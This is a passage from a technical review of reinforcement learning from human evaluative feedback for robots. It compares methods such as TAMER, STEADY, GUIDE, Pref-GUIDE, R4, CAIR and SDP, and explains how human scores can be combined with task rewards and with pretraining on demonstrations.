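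Agreement can be much higher when trained raters judge whole attempts. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts rated recorded robot episodes from 1 to 10. On average, each expert's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the consensus of the others. A stricter measure of agreement, which also requires the scores to match, was 0.88 for a single expert. In *PROVE* (2026), two annotators marked 1,000 simulated attempts as success or failure and agreed on 95.4% of them. The main annotator followed fixed rules for what counts as completing the task and could replay unclear cases.

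These raters had more experience, more time and clearer criteria than the online workers, so we can't tell from the studies which of these mattered most. They also had an easier question to answer, because people can usually see at the end whether a robot has finished a job, while the value of one three-second movement depends on what comes next.

### STEADY: sorting a person's scores into praise and criticism

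If one person's 6 is praise and another's is criticism, a fixed cut-off at 5 will misread one of them. Yu and colleagues' filter, STEADY, learns where each person's dividing line lies. It works on the scores alone and passes the result to an existing learning algorithm:

1. **Start with a rough split.** Among the first 20 scores, those above the average go into a positive group and the rest into a negative group.
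2. **Place each new score.** The filter tries the score in both groups and keeps it where it leaves the groups further apart. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move, on average, to turn into the other.
3. **Give the score a weight.** The weight starts at 1. If the score lies beyond its group's mean, on the side away from the other group, the filter adds the share of the group between the two means and the share between the group's own mean and the score. If the score lies on the side towards the other group, the filter subtracts the first share instead of adding it.
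4. **Reduce the overlap.** If the score lies within three standard deviations of both means, the filter moves the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group. It doesn't move the new score itself.
5. **Pass on the result.** The learner receives the weight with a plus or minus sign in place of the original number.

Suppose a generous rater's scores so far are 8, 9, 8 and 9 in the positive group and 5, 5, 6 and 5 in the negative group. If the next score is a 6, adding it to the negative group leaves the two means 3.1 points apart, while adding it to the positive group leaves them 2.75 apart. STEADY chooses the larger gap and so treats the 6 as criticism, whereas a fixed cut-off at 5 would have treated it as praise.

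To test the STEADY filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER learner on each worker's feedback and ran each learner ten times on the real arm. The task reward ranged from −50 to 14. Scalar scores filtered with STEADY produced an average reward 4.22 points higher than binary feedback and 5.12 points higher than raw scalar scores. STEADY also beat a fixed cut-off by 4.99 points and a cut-off at the average of the last 20 scores by 6.07 points.

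All the learners started untrained, and the workers had scored recordings of a different, partly trained policy. No worker watched their own learner improve, so the experiment doesn't test STEADY against the changes of standard that MacGlashan and colleagues found. The first step could also cause trouble on a competent robot, because if nearly all of the first 20 movements are good, the split at the average will still label some of them as bad.

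### What happens when the person stops scoring?

People cannot score a robot indefinitely, so *GUIDE* trains a network to predict their scores from what the agent sees and does. The network learns while the trainer is still scoring. During this time, GUIDE adds the trainer's slider scores to the task reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total. One in five trajectories is held back from the network's training to check that it isn't merely memorising. When the trainer leaves, the network's predictions replace the trainer's scores.

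Fifty adults with no experience of the system each guided initially untrained agents in three simulated games. One was bowling, and in the other two the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent in a maze it could only partly see. In the longer protocol, each person scored for ten minutes, and then the replacement took over for another ten. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same algorithm's without human scoring, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's level in half the time. It made little difference in bowling.

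The replacement network's contribution is harder to judge. *GUIDE* shows some sensible predictions on new trajectories but has no comparison with an agent that continues without the network. The results also depended on the trainer. People who did better on tests of reflexes and spatial reasoning tended to produce better agents. The strength of the link is unclear, because the reported correlation coefficient, 7.522, is impossible (the maximum is 1).

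GUIDE's replacement network is built on the assumption that a person always gives the same behaviour the same score. Ji and Chen looked at the recorded scores from the same 50 people and found near-identical moments, at least 100 time steps apart, that had received very different scores. They suggest that trainers first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. They give plots and examples as evidence, but not a measured rate of disagreement.

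Their method, Pref-GUIDE, turns scores into comparisons. Suppose that a score is the quality of the behaviour plus a standard that shifts over time:

score = quality + b

If the offset b falls from 0 to −0.4 during the session, the same behaviour gets 0.5 early on and 0.1 later. A network that fits the scores directly will predict about 0.3. But two clips that the person scored within a few seconds of each other have almost the same b, so subtracting one score from the other almost cancels it.

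Pref-GUIDE takes ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as the preferred one. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model r then learns to predict these preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If one clip's predicted reward is one point higher than another's, it should win the comparison about 73% of the time. Removing either the five-second window or the ties made the resulting policies worse. But with the window, no pair directly compares an early clip with a late one, and clips only seconds apart may differ little.

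Pref-GUIDE Individual, the simplest version, trains a separate reward model on each person's scores. Pref-GUIDE Voting has all 50 people's models vote on each pair of clips and trains a final model on the averaged votes, so no one has to score anything new. If 35 of the 50 models favour the first clip, the average is 0.7, which preserves the degree of disagreement.

After the human trainers stopped, Ji and Chen continued training the agents for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the maze games. With the 15 trainers with the best test results, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game, so comparisons don't make up for poor scores. Voting gave the best results in both groups. In the maze games, it even beat a detailed reward that experts designed by hand.

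This second phase is closer to refining an existing policy than most of the experiments here, because each agent had already learned something in the first phase, though it had learned from the same trainer's scores and the task reward. Voting also requires many people who want the same thing. A household robot with one owner doesn't have them, and averaging strangers' scores could remove the preferences the owner wanted to teach.

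### Learning from ratings of whole attempts

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) also uses the order of the scores, but with ratings of recorded clips instead of live feedback. Its method, R4, trains a reward model to put clips in the same order by total predicted reward as the person's ratings do. An earlier method, RbRL, assigns each rating a range of predicted totals and pushes every clip towards the middle of its range. The designer must choose the boundaries, and the method ignores differences between clips with the same rating.

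At each training step, R4 picks one clip from every rating class and ranks the clips by their predicted totals. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference:

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3

Ranks change in whole-number jumps, which give a neural network no gradient to train on, so R4 uses a smooth approximation of ranks. The loss reaches zero when the order is right, regardless of how far apart the person considers the ratings to be.

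Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the person's true reward function, R4's solutions are exactly the reward functions that order the rating classes correctly. With noisy ratings, minimizing the loss pushes predictions towards the average rating a clip would receive, so random slips do limited harm. But a consistent bias that puts poor attempts above good ones would teach the model the wrong order.

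Eight people tested the method, seven of them with a background in computing. Seven people rated clips of Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, and six rated Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They received guidance on what good behaviour looked like, could replay or skip clips, and chose their own rating scales, which had 4 to 12 classes. For each person and task, the researchers used 100 ratings to train five reward models, then trained a policy from scratch with each model.

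| Task | Average final return, R4 | Average final return, RbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper (higher is better) | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences are statistically significant, and R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Raters found the work easy, with an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. However, some raters put only one clip in a class. R4 draws a clip from every class at each step, so it uses that clip in every comparison, and a mistake in the clip's rating could have a large effect.

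The human ratings came from a fixed set of recordings, so raters weren't reacting to a robot that was learning from them. R4 also has a version for feedback during training. It starts by making fine distinctions between poor attempts, then groups those attempts together as better ones appear. This imitates the way people's standards rise, but Kharyal and colleagues tested it only with simulated ratings.

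### Can people tell whether an update helped?

After giving feedback, a person has to decide whether to keep the new policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this decision with 280 online participants and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The feedback again consisted of corrections. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked better actions where they disagreed with it. The system then chose, from a small set of pretrained policies, the one that best matched all their corrections so far.

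In a control group that received every update automatically, 74% of the updates improved the agent's score on the board where the person had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 different boards. The other 35% brought no general improvement, even though they followed the person's corrections as closely as the available policies allowed.

The other participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group watched both policies on the board they had just corrected, and another watched on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update had failed to improve the agent's average over the 18 boards, the first group correctly kept the old policy only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the second. The researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse, but people tended to assume that their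 feedback had helped.

Watching the same board did help people recognise improvement on it. When an update had improved the agent's performance there, the first group chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the second group. The first group also felt more strongly that the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent. The demonstrations people found most informative about their feedback were thus a poor guide to the agent's behaviour on other boards.

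Being able to reject bad updates led to better final agents, which averaged 9.77 in the group that saw the most revealing board and 8.11 in the control group. But finding that board required a known scoring formula, which someone teaching a robot by approval usually doesn't have. A practical substitute would be to run the old and new policies side by side on tasks the feedback didn't cover, including some the pretrained robot already did well.

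## How can human approval be combined with a task reward?

Code that checks whether the robot has finished its task gives a reward that doesn't drift during the session or vary between trainers. However, this task reward often arrives late. A chess program, for example, may receive 0 for every move until the game ends. A person can judge a move almost at once because they can see where it leads, but people also make mistakes, get bored and accept mediocre play. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) therefore describes human scores as rich but flawed and the task reward as poor but flawless. The task reward is flawless only because the best behaviour is defined as whatever earns the most of it, so the code can still reward the wrong thing.

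Results from Mountain Car, a simple simulated task, fit this description. A car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one, and it receives a reward of −1 for every time step. TAMER agents trained by 19 people did well within a few episodes, but many agents that learned from the task reward alone later overtook them. Knox and Stone expected combining human feedback with the task reward to help most where an agent must explore for a long time before receiving any informative reward. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which Zhang and colleagues use as a running example, is hard for this reason.

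### Eight ways to use a trained reward model

In the 2010 study, the person finished scoring before reinforcement learning began. The scores had been used to train a TAMER reward model, H(s, a), with predictions between −1 and 1. Knox and Stone kept this model fixed and used it to guide SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values. After each step, SARSA(λ) moves the value Q(s, a) towards the reward it has just received plus the value of the next action. It usually takes the action with the highest Q.

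The human model can therefore enter through the reward, through Q or through the choice of action:

| Where H enters | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward shaping | Adds a fading multiple of H to the task reward |
| Reward | Potential from H | Adds a bonus for reaching a state whose best predicted score is higher |
| Q | Extra feature | Gives H to Q as one more input |
| Q | Starting values | Trains Q to match a multiple of H before learning begins |
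| Q | Q augmentation | Adds a fixed multiple of H wherever the algorithm uses Q |
| Action | Extra action | Adds "do what TAMER would do" to the list of actions |
| Action | Action biasing | Adds a fading multiple of H to Q, but only when choosing an action |
| Action | Control sharing | Lets TAMER choose the action with a fading probability |

One formula from each group makes the difference clear. Reward shaping replaces the task reward R with

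R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w × H(s, a)

The starting-values method sets

Q(s, a) ← c × H(s, a)

before the first episode, with c a constant. Action biasing leaves both the reward and the update of Q alone, and picks

a = the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w × H(s, a)

In reward shaping and action biasing, the weight w shrinks by 2% after each episode, so it halves in about 34 episodes and falls to 13% of its starting value after 100. The weight fades because H contains the trainer's mistakes and never improves. The learner can use H early, while Q is still poor, and the task reward determines its behavior later.

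Knox and Stone ran each method at least 30 times, for 500 episodes each, with two human models, one from a typical trainer among the 19 and one from the best. They compared each method with SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone on total reward over the run and on reward in the last 100 episodes.

Action biasing and control sharing outperformed both SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone on both measures, with either human model. Action biasing earned the most reward overall. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also beat SARSA(λ), but over the whole run they did not beat the best trainer's TAMER agent. Even after 1,000 episodes, SARSA(λ) alone remained behind almost all the methods that had beaten it in 500, so the gains did not come only from faster learning.

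The extra feature made learning consistently worse. Knox and Stone suggest that this is because a single change to the feature's weight shifts Q for every state and action. The extra action helped with the best trainer's model but did much worse with the typical one. The starting-values method gave only a small improvement, and the potential built from H had little effect.

These results depended on Q's initial values. A good policy reaches the goal in about 120 steps or fewer, so a Q of 0 is far too optimistic. Any action the car tries then drops in value while untried actions stay at 0, so following the trainer's advice makes the advised actions look worse than the alternatives. Starting Q at about −120 mostly removed this problem, although SARSA(λ) alone did better with the optimistic start. A pretrained robot could have the same problem if its policy is good but its Q network is new,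 because the actions it already performs well would be the first to lose value.

These results come from one toy task with a two-number state and three actions, and the researchers reported each method at its best-performing setting. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) retested the four successful methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing again performed best, and they also worked over a wider range of weights. On the new task, Q augmentation beat both of the methods it combines, but by a smaller margin. Reward shaping made no significant difference there, even at its best weight. Knox and Stone conclude that human scores should influence which actions the agent tries but not the update to Q.

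### Why praise should not simply become reward

Reward shaping can also change which behaviour is optimal, as with the robot that backs off so that it can be praised for approaching again. For example, suppose a robot arm is either far from a socket or near it. When far, it can approach. When near, it can back off or insert the plug. Inserting the plug ends the attempt and gives a task reward of 1. The trainer gives +1 for approaching, −0.5 for backing off and +1 for inserting. A reward counts for 95% as much if it comes one step later.

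With the task reward alone, inserting the plug is worth 1 to a robot near the socket, and moving back and forth for ever is worth nothing. If the scores are part of the reward, inserting is worth 2. Backing off and approaching again earns

−0.5 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.45

and the robot can repeat this every two steps. The total for doing so indefinitely is

0.45 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 4.6

A robot that maximises this total never plugs anything in, although every score the trainer gave was sensible.

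Human scores can reward a learner for going in circles without finishing the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 online workers to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Workers scored single steps on a scale from −1 to 1. For 36 of the 39 workers, the scores around a six-step loop that returned to its start without reaching the house added up to a positive total. The average total was +1.20. One group of 17 tended to praise any step on the path, even one away from the house, so a dog that maximised praise could have paced up and down the path.

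The workers did not think dogs ignore future treats. When Ho and colleagues asked, 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. They seem to have meant their scores as comments on whether each step was right. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one scripted dog over eight simulated days. They praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but 24 still gave a positive total around the loop. Praising familiar behaviour less therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

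Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids such loops. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ, which might measure how close the arm is to the socket. The bonus for a step is

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.95 in the example. Let Φ be 0 far from the socket, 1 near it and 0 once the attempt has ended. Approaching now earns 0.95 and backing off costs 1. For a robot near the socket, the bonuses from looping for ever add up to −1. Inserting the plug also brings a bonus of −1. Finishing is still worth exactly 1 more than looping, as it was under the task reward alone.

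The same cancellation happens on every route. Each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. All the options from that state shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, bonuses of any other form can make a worse policy look best. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner receiving potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without bonuses whose Q values start out higher by the potential.

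Human approval doesn't convert easily into a potential. Knox and Stone used the highest predicted score in each state as Φ. In the socket example, this is +1 both far from the socket, for approaching, and near it, for inserting, so moving between them earns no bonus. The weak results in Mountain Car led them to suggest that people's scores mostly compare the actions available in one state and contain little information about which states are better.

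Action biasing avoids the loop by keeping the trainer's scores out of Q. From the task reward alone, Q is 1 for inserting the plug and 0.9 for backing off, because after backing off the robot can approach again and insert the plug two steps later. The trainer's scores then make the robot favor inserting even more. If a careless trainer praised backing off instead, the robot might back off for a while, but Q would still be higher for inserting, so the robot would insert the plug once w had faded enough. If w never faded, the bias could keep the robot from finishing.

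Fading the human scores can also stop reward shaping from favouring loops, but slowly. With the scores multiplied by w, looping is worth 4.6w and inserting is worth 1 + w, so looping is better until w falls below 0.28. That takes 64 episodes from a starting weight of 1, and each episode needs a time limit because a looping robot never finishes. The learner also has to correct the Q values it learned before then. *GUIDE*, which adds slider scores to the task reward, also has no general guarantee against such loops.

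According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct bonuses without this guarantee. Its absence matters less when an engineer can test a fixed bonus, notice a loop and rewrite the formula, but scores from a live trainer are harder to check in advance.

Fading also has a drawback when the person wants something the task reward leaves out. Suppose a pretrained delivery robot has a Q of 0.6 for driving fast and 0.5 for driving slowly, and its owner prefers slow. The reward model predicts −0.5 for fast and +0.5 for slow. With w at 0.3, the biased values are 0.45 and 0.65, and the robot slows down. If w shrinks by 2% per episode, it is below 0.1 after 55 episodes, and the robot speeds up again. Knox and Stone intended this, since in their work only the task reward defines good behaviour. But to an owner with a lasting preference,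 the robot would seem to have forgotten what it was taught.

### Scoring a policy that is already learning

A weight that only fades is also unsuitable when the trainer can return at any time. For live scoring, Knox and Stone made the weight depend on how recently the person had trained the agent in similar situations:

w = c × (e · f) / (sum of the entries of f)

Here f lists how strongly each feature of the current situation is active, and e lists how recently the person trained each feature, as a number between 0 and 1. During training, the entries of e for active features grow until they reach 1. At other times, all entries of e decay. The fraction might be 0.9 in a region the person has just trained and 0.05 in one they haven't. The constant c sets the maximum influence.

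One of the researchers trained agents with this system in Mountain Car and cart pole. The researcher began scoring either in the first episode or after the agent had learned from the task reward for 20 or 25 episodes, when its policy was much improved but still had clear flaws. In every condition, the agents earned a higher average reward than SARSA(λ) alone. Even in one of the less clear-cut cases, control sharing with a late start on cart pole, the average was almost double.

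Knox and Stone then tested whether what agents had learned before the first score helped them afterward. They compared agents over equally long periods starting when scoring began. Agents that had already learned from the task reward did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, even though the trainer had fewer episodes in which to score them.

This is a small test of refining a partly trained policy with live scores, and its results favour keeping the old policy. With the bias, the agent still follows Q wherever the person hasn't given feedback, whereas a new TAMER model would replace the old policy completely. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer had helped design the algorithm. Control sharing can also make live scoring hard, because the agent may switch between two policies from one step to the next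 and behave erratically.

### CAIR: two policies mixed by their disagreement

TAMER chooses from a short list of actions, which suits few robot arms. *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* extended it to movements of any size. However, in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022) argue that no earlier method of this kind had matched ordinary reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Their algorithm, CAIR, trains one policy on the teacher's good/bad labels and another on the task reward. Both use soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose policy outputs the mean μ and spread σ of a normal distribution and draws the action from it.

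CAIR computes the mean of the final action in three steps:

d = KL divergence between the two policies' distributions, both with spread σ_env

w = the smaller of tanh(d) and κ

μ = w × μ_teach + (1 − w) × μ_env

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and tanh squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The designer sets κ, the most weight the teacher's policy can ever have. The final action keeps the spread of the task-reward policy. For a movement in one dimension, the divergence reduces to

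d = (μ_teach − μ_env)² / (2 × σ_env²)

Suppose the task-reward policy recommends staying still, the teacher's policy recommends moving 1 centimetre to the right, and the spread is 1 centimetre. Then d is 0.5, w is 0.46, and the arm moves 0.46 centimetres to the right on average. If the two recommendations differ by only 0.2 centimetres, w is 0.02 and the teacher's policy has almost no effect.

For the same disagreement, this rule gives the teacher's policy more weight when the task-reward policy is more certain, up to κ. If the spread shrinks to 0.5 centimetres, the same 1-centimetre disagreement gives a d of 2, and tanh(d) rises to 0.96. This is the opposite of COACH's damping. A person could quickly override a confident mistake, or a good habit if their advice is bad, and κ is the only protection against the latter. An earlier method by Sridharan, which Knox and Stone describe, instead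 gives the human model more influence when it agrees with Q.

Sheidlower and colleagues tested CAIR on two simulated robots, with scripted teachers instead of people. In one task, a robot had to push a ball to any of four corners. The task reward was 0 while the ball was at a corner and −1 otherwise, and the teacher approved whenever the robot pushed the ball. CAIR reached 50% success in about 25 minutes and did much better than the alternatives, including six parallel learners running a standard method for sparse rewards.

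It also overtook DQN-TAMER, an earlier combination of TAMER and reinforcement learning, even when DQN-TAMER's teacher compared every action with those of a fully trained expert, which no person could do at normal speed. DQN-TAMER has to choose from a short list of fixed movements, which limits its precision however good the feedback is.

The other task was teaching a two-legged robot to walk. The task reward was already detailed, with points for distance and penalties for falling and effort. The teacher approved when the robot moved forward at a visible speed, stayed upright and had one leg off the ground. CAIR learned quickly at first, but some standard algorithms overtook it. Sheidlower and colleagues suspect that once the robot could walk, the teacher approved of nearly everything, so its feedback stopped being useful.

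They expect CAIR to reach an optimal policy even if the teacher stops giving feedback, because the task-reward policy keeps learning separately. But the published rule doesn't phase out the teacher's policy, so an outdated one would still influence the robot's actions wherever the two policies disagree, unless the designer lowers κ. The experiments also measured learning from early in training, so they don't show how the rule affects a policy that already works. In a later online study, which Sheidlower lists among his projects, people gave live feedback while a simulated robot learned. His summary reports better performance than standard reinforcement learning and earlier interactive methods.

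### Robot studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has also looked for signals that take less effort than pressing a button. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) turned decoded brain signals into a frequent reward for a simulated Kinova arm, which had to pick up and place an object while avoiding an obstacle. The resulting policy performed significantly better than one trained with a sparse task reward and about as well as one trained with a detailed hand-written reward. However, using the human signal as a reward offers no general protection against loops.

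*Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a reward learned from people's preferences to a hand-written reward that serves only as a rough first guess. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about which of two clips of a simulated robot opening a window was better. The combined reward led to faster learning and higher success than PEBBLE, which learns its reward from preferences alone. The influence of people's judgements does not fade, because they are meant to correct the reward as well as speed up learning. The result may not carry over to live scores, since the volunteers compared clips.

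*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of robots learning from people, published between 2020 and 2025. In five, the robot had some training on the task before anyone gave feedback. Ten of the 20 were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants.

Coroiu and colleagues used a virtual-reality experiment to study how a robot should move around people. Code can compute physical safety from the time left before a collision, but only the person can report whether they feel safe. They found that feedback reflected perceived safety better when people gave it whenever they chose than when the system asked for it. A task reward based on collisions would not capture perceived safety, so a learner that fades out the human scores would eventually lose that information.

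## Does training on demonstrations first reduce the feedback needed?

An untrained robot makes many obvious mistakes that its trainer has to score, so training it first on demonstrations or old recordings should save some of that work. Most experiments support this, but few of them combine such initial training with live scores from a person. Initial training can also make some mistakes harder to correct.

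### What the robot can keep from earlier data

Earlier data can supply policy weights, a starting reward model or stored experience, and each saves the trainer a different part of the work.

Pretraining a policy, for example by behaviour cloning, sets its *weights* (the parameters of its network) so that the person does not have to teach the basic movement. An arm that already reaches the plug needs scores only for the grasp and the pull. CEILing got this kind of start from ten demonstrations, and COACH can start directly from pretrained weights.

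A *starting reward model* is an initial guess at what the person will approve of. It spares the person from having to teach the robot the easy judgements, such as that moving away from the plug is bad. TAMER needs this kind of start.

*Stored experience* is a record of states, actions and what happened next. It contains no approval or disapproval unless someone adds it, but the learner can train on it repeatedly. Whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm can also recalculate the reward of every stored step, so a single new score can affect thousands of old steps without the robot having to repeat them while the person watches.

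### One demonstration as a starting reward model

In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) gave a TAMER agent a reward model before its trainer gave any feedback. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid of 30 squares. The goal was right next to the start but behind a wall, so the shortest route took 19 moves.

The trainer steered the agent to the goal once with the keyboard. An *inverse reinforcement learning* algorithm then fitted a reward function to the route, adjusting the reward of each square until the policy that collects the most reward visited the squares about as often as the trainer had. This reward function became TAMER's initial H, which the trainer corrected with live scores.

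Unlike the original TAMER, this agent planned ahead by simulating sequences of moves and adding up the predicted scores, with later ones discounted by a factor γ. Such planning updates only the squares that the agent visits or simulates. An agent that never gets near the goal receives no scores there, so it has little reason to go there. A demonstration solves this problem by bringing the agent near the goal, where it can receive scores.

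One of the researchers trained ten agents with a demonstration and ten without at each of four discount factors, and continued each time until the agent found the shortest route. With the demonstration, the agent needed significantly fewer scores at every setting, and the saving was largest at a γ of 0.99. (Li and colleagues show the totals only as bars in a chart.) The share of positive scores also rose:

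| Discount factor γ | Positive scores without demonstration | Positive scores with demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 28% |

With the demonstration, the trainer spent less time criticising, although most scores were still negative. Training took three or four episodes instead of five to eight at the two higher discount factors, and about one fewer episode at the two lower ones. The first episode was about as long with the demonstration as without it.

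The savings are real but overstated. The trainer knew which agents had the demonstration, and the comparison counts only the scores given, not the work of steering the agent to produce the demonstration. In such a small grid, one good demonstration also passes through about two thirds of the squares and shows the right move in each. A robot arm has far more states, and a single demonstration covers almost none of them. *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback* (Huang, Juan and colleagues, 2021) later combined human scores with adversarial imitation, which trains a policy until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrations.

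### Learning from bad data

Demonstrations need someone who can do the task, but almost any robot can produce failures. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use failures to save scores. Their method, SDP, works in four steps:

1. **Collect poor behaviour.** In the main experiments, a simulated robot took 50,000 random steps.
2. **Label it.** Every step receives the lowest possible reward, here 0, without anyone looking at it.
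3. **Pretrain the reward model.** The model learns to predict these labels.
4. **Fill the replay buffer.** The learner trains on the same data and practises briefly, which changes its behaviour. The teacher then starts scoring.

An untrained reward model gives random values to everything, including flailing. Bad data helps correct those values, which otherwise only the teacher's feedback could do. Each score in these experiments covered a 50-step clip, so scoring all the random data by hand would have taken 1,000 scores. The brief practice also helps because it gives the teacher something other than the original flailing to judge.

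The labels are slightly wrong because even random movement earns some reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true rewards stayed below 0.3 for a simulated two-legged walker and below 0.01 for a running robot. They reached almost 1 for a four-legged robot, so the assumption that random movement earns no reward fits that task less well.

For scalar feedback, Muslimani and Taylor used only a simulated teacher, which rated each clip by its exact total reward. They compared SDP with the same learner without the pretraining (R-PEBBLE) and with a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous movements. All the methods had access to the random data. The table shows the average final return over five runs, where higher is better:

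| Task | SDP | R-PEBBLE | Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 931 | 363 | 33 |
| Running | 863 | 522 | 31 |
| Four-legged walking | 777 | 544 | 74 |

All these differences are statistically significant. With as few as 60 scores, SDP's final performance was about as good as that of a learner that received the true reward at every step. But a teacher that calculates its scores exactly stays consistent, while a person's scoring may drift, and a person's lowest score may not mean the same thing as the label of 0.

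The preference results cover more tasks and include real people. Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-learning algorithms on nine simulated tasks. With a simulated teacher, it significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. Then 16 people compared pairs of two-second clips. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance with 40 choices, and 12 taught a pole on a cart to do the same with 48 (three did both). SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in learning speed or final performance. This suggests that the head start still helps when human feedback is inconsistent, at least when people compare clips instead of rating them.

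In further tests with the simulated teacher, skipping either the pretraining of the reward model or the filling of the buffer made the results worse. So did leaving the buffer's labels at 0 instead of updating them as the reward model improved. Poor data from a related task worked about as well as data from the task itself. For example, recordings of a robot learning to open a drawer helped it learn to open a door.

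SDP failed when the data came from a fully trained policy, because the labels trained the reward model to score good behaviour as worthless. This limits its use on a pretrained robot, whose recordings are mostly competent. Even a failed attempt might contain a good approach and a good grasp before the plug slips. SDP would label all of it as bad, so someone would have to pick out the bad stretches first.

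### The Cycle-of-Learning

Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, proposed to carry over weights, reward model and data through a whole course of training. They modelled it on the way a teacher demonstrates a new skill, steps in when the student goes wrong, and later only comments. The robot gains more control at each stage:

| Stage | What the person does | What the robot learns |
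|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task | A cloned policy and a first reward model |
| Intervention | Takes over when needed | A better policy and reward model, and a first critic |
| Evaluation | Scores the robot's behaviour | Updates to the policy, critic and reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | Further updates, with rewards from the reward model |

The system could move to the next stage when performance reaches a set level or stops improving, or when the person has no more demonstrations to give. It could also switch when the robot's actions have a higher estimated advantage than the person's.

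The proposal contains no experiments. Its evaluation stage trains the critic on the scores as if they were rewards to accumulate, so a robot could learn to repeat the same loop of actions to collect praise. Waytowich and colleagues note that a person's scores change with the robot's policy, but their algorithm doesn't correct for this.

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, tested the first two stages, demonstrations followed by interventions. Four people taught a simulated drone to land within half a metre of the centre of a pad. After ten episodes of demonstrations and ten with interventions, the drone landed successfully 90% of the time, compared with 76% after 20 demonstrations. The mixed training also used 38% fewer recorded human actions, and 32% fewer on average across all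 the amounts of training tested. Interventions alone, starting from a random policy, did worst, which is some evidence that a cloned policy makes later human input more useful. But that input consisted of corrections, and the researchers left the use of scores to future work.

A later experiment went straight from demonstrations to reinforcement learning with a task reward. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, kept the demonstrations in a separate buffer and drew a quarter of every training batch from it. They also kept an imitation term in the loss, which pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions. By removing one part at a time, they could see what each contributed to landing a simulated spacecraft:

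| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full method | 262 |
| Full method without pretraining | 253 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 153 |
| Behaviour cloning only | −49 |
| Cloned weights, then ordinary reinforcement learning | −57 |
| Full method without the imitation term | −106 |

Pretraining gave the policy a better start, but the version without it caught up after several hundred thousand steps. Starting from cloned weights alone did worse than starting from scratch. That policy began reinforcement learning with an untrained critic and no demonstrations in its buffer, either of which could explain the result. Continuing to imitate the stored demonstrations helped most in the long run, although each average comes from only three runs, and the runs without the imitation term varied enormously.

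Neither experiment measures how much training on demonstrations first reduces the number of scores needed, because no one gave scores in either. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020), a dissertation on the framework, has a chapter on each experiment but none devoted to testing the evaluation stage.

### When the head start is wrong

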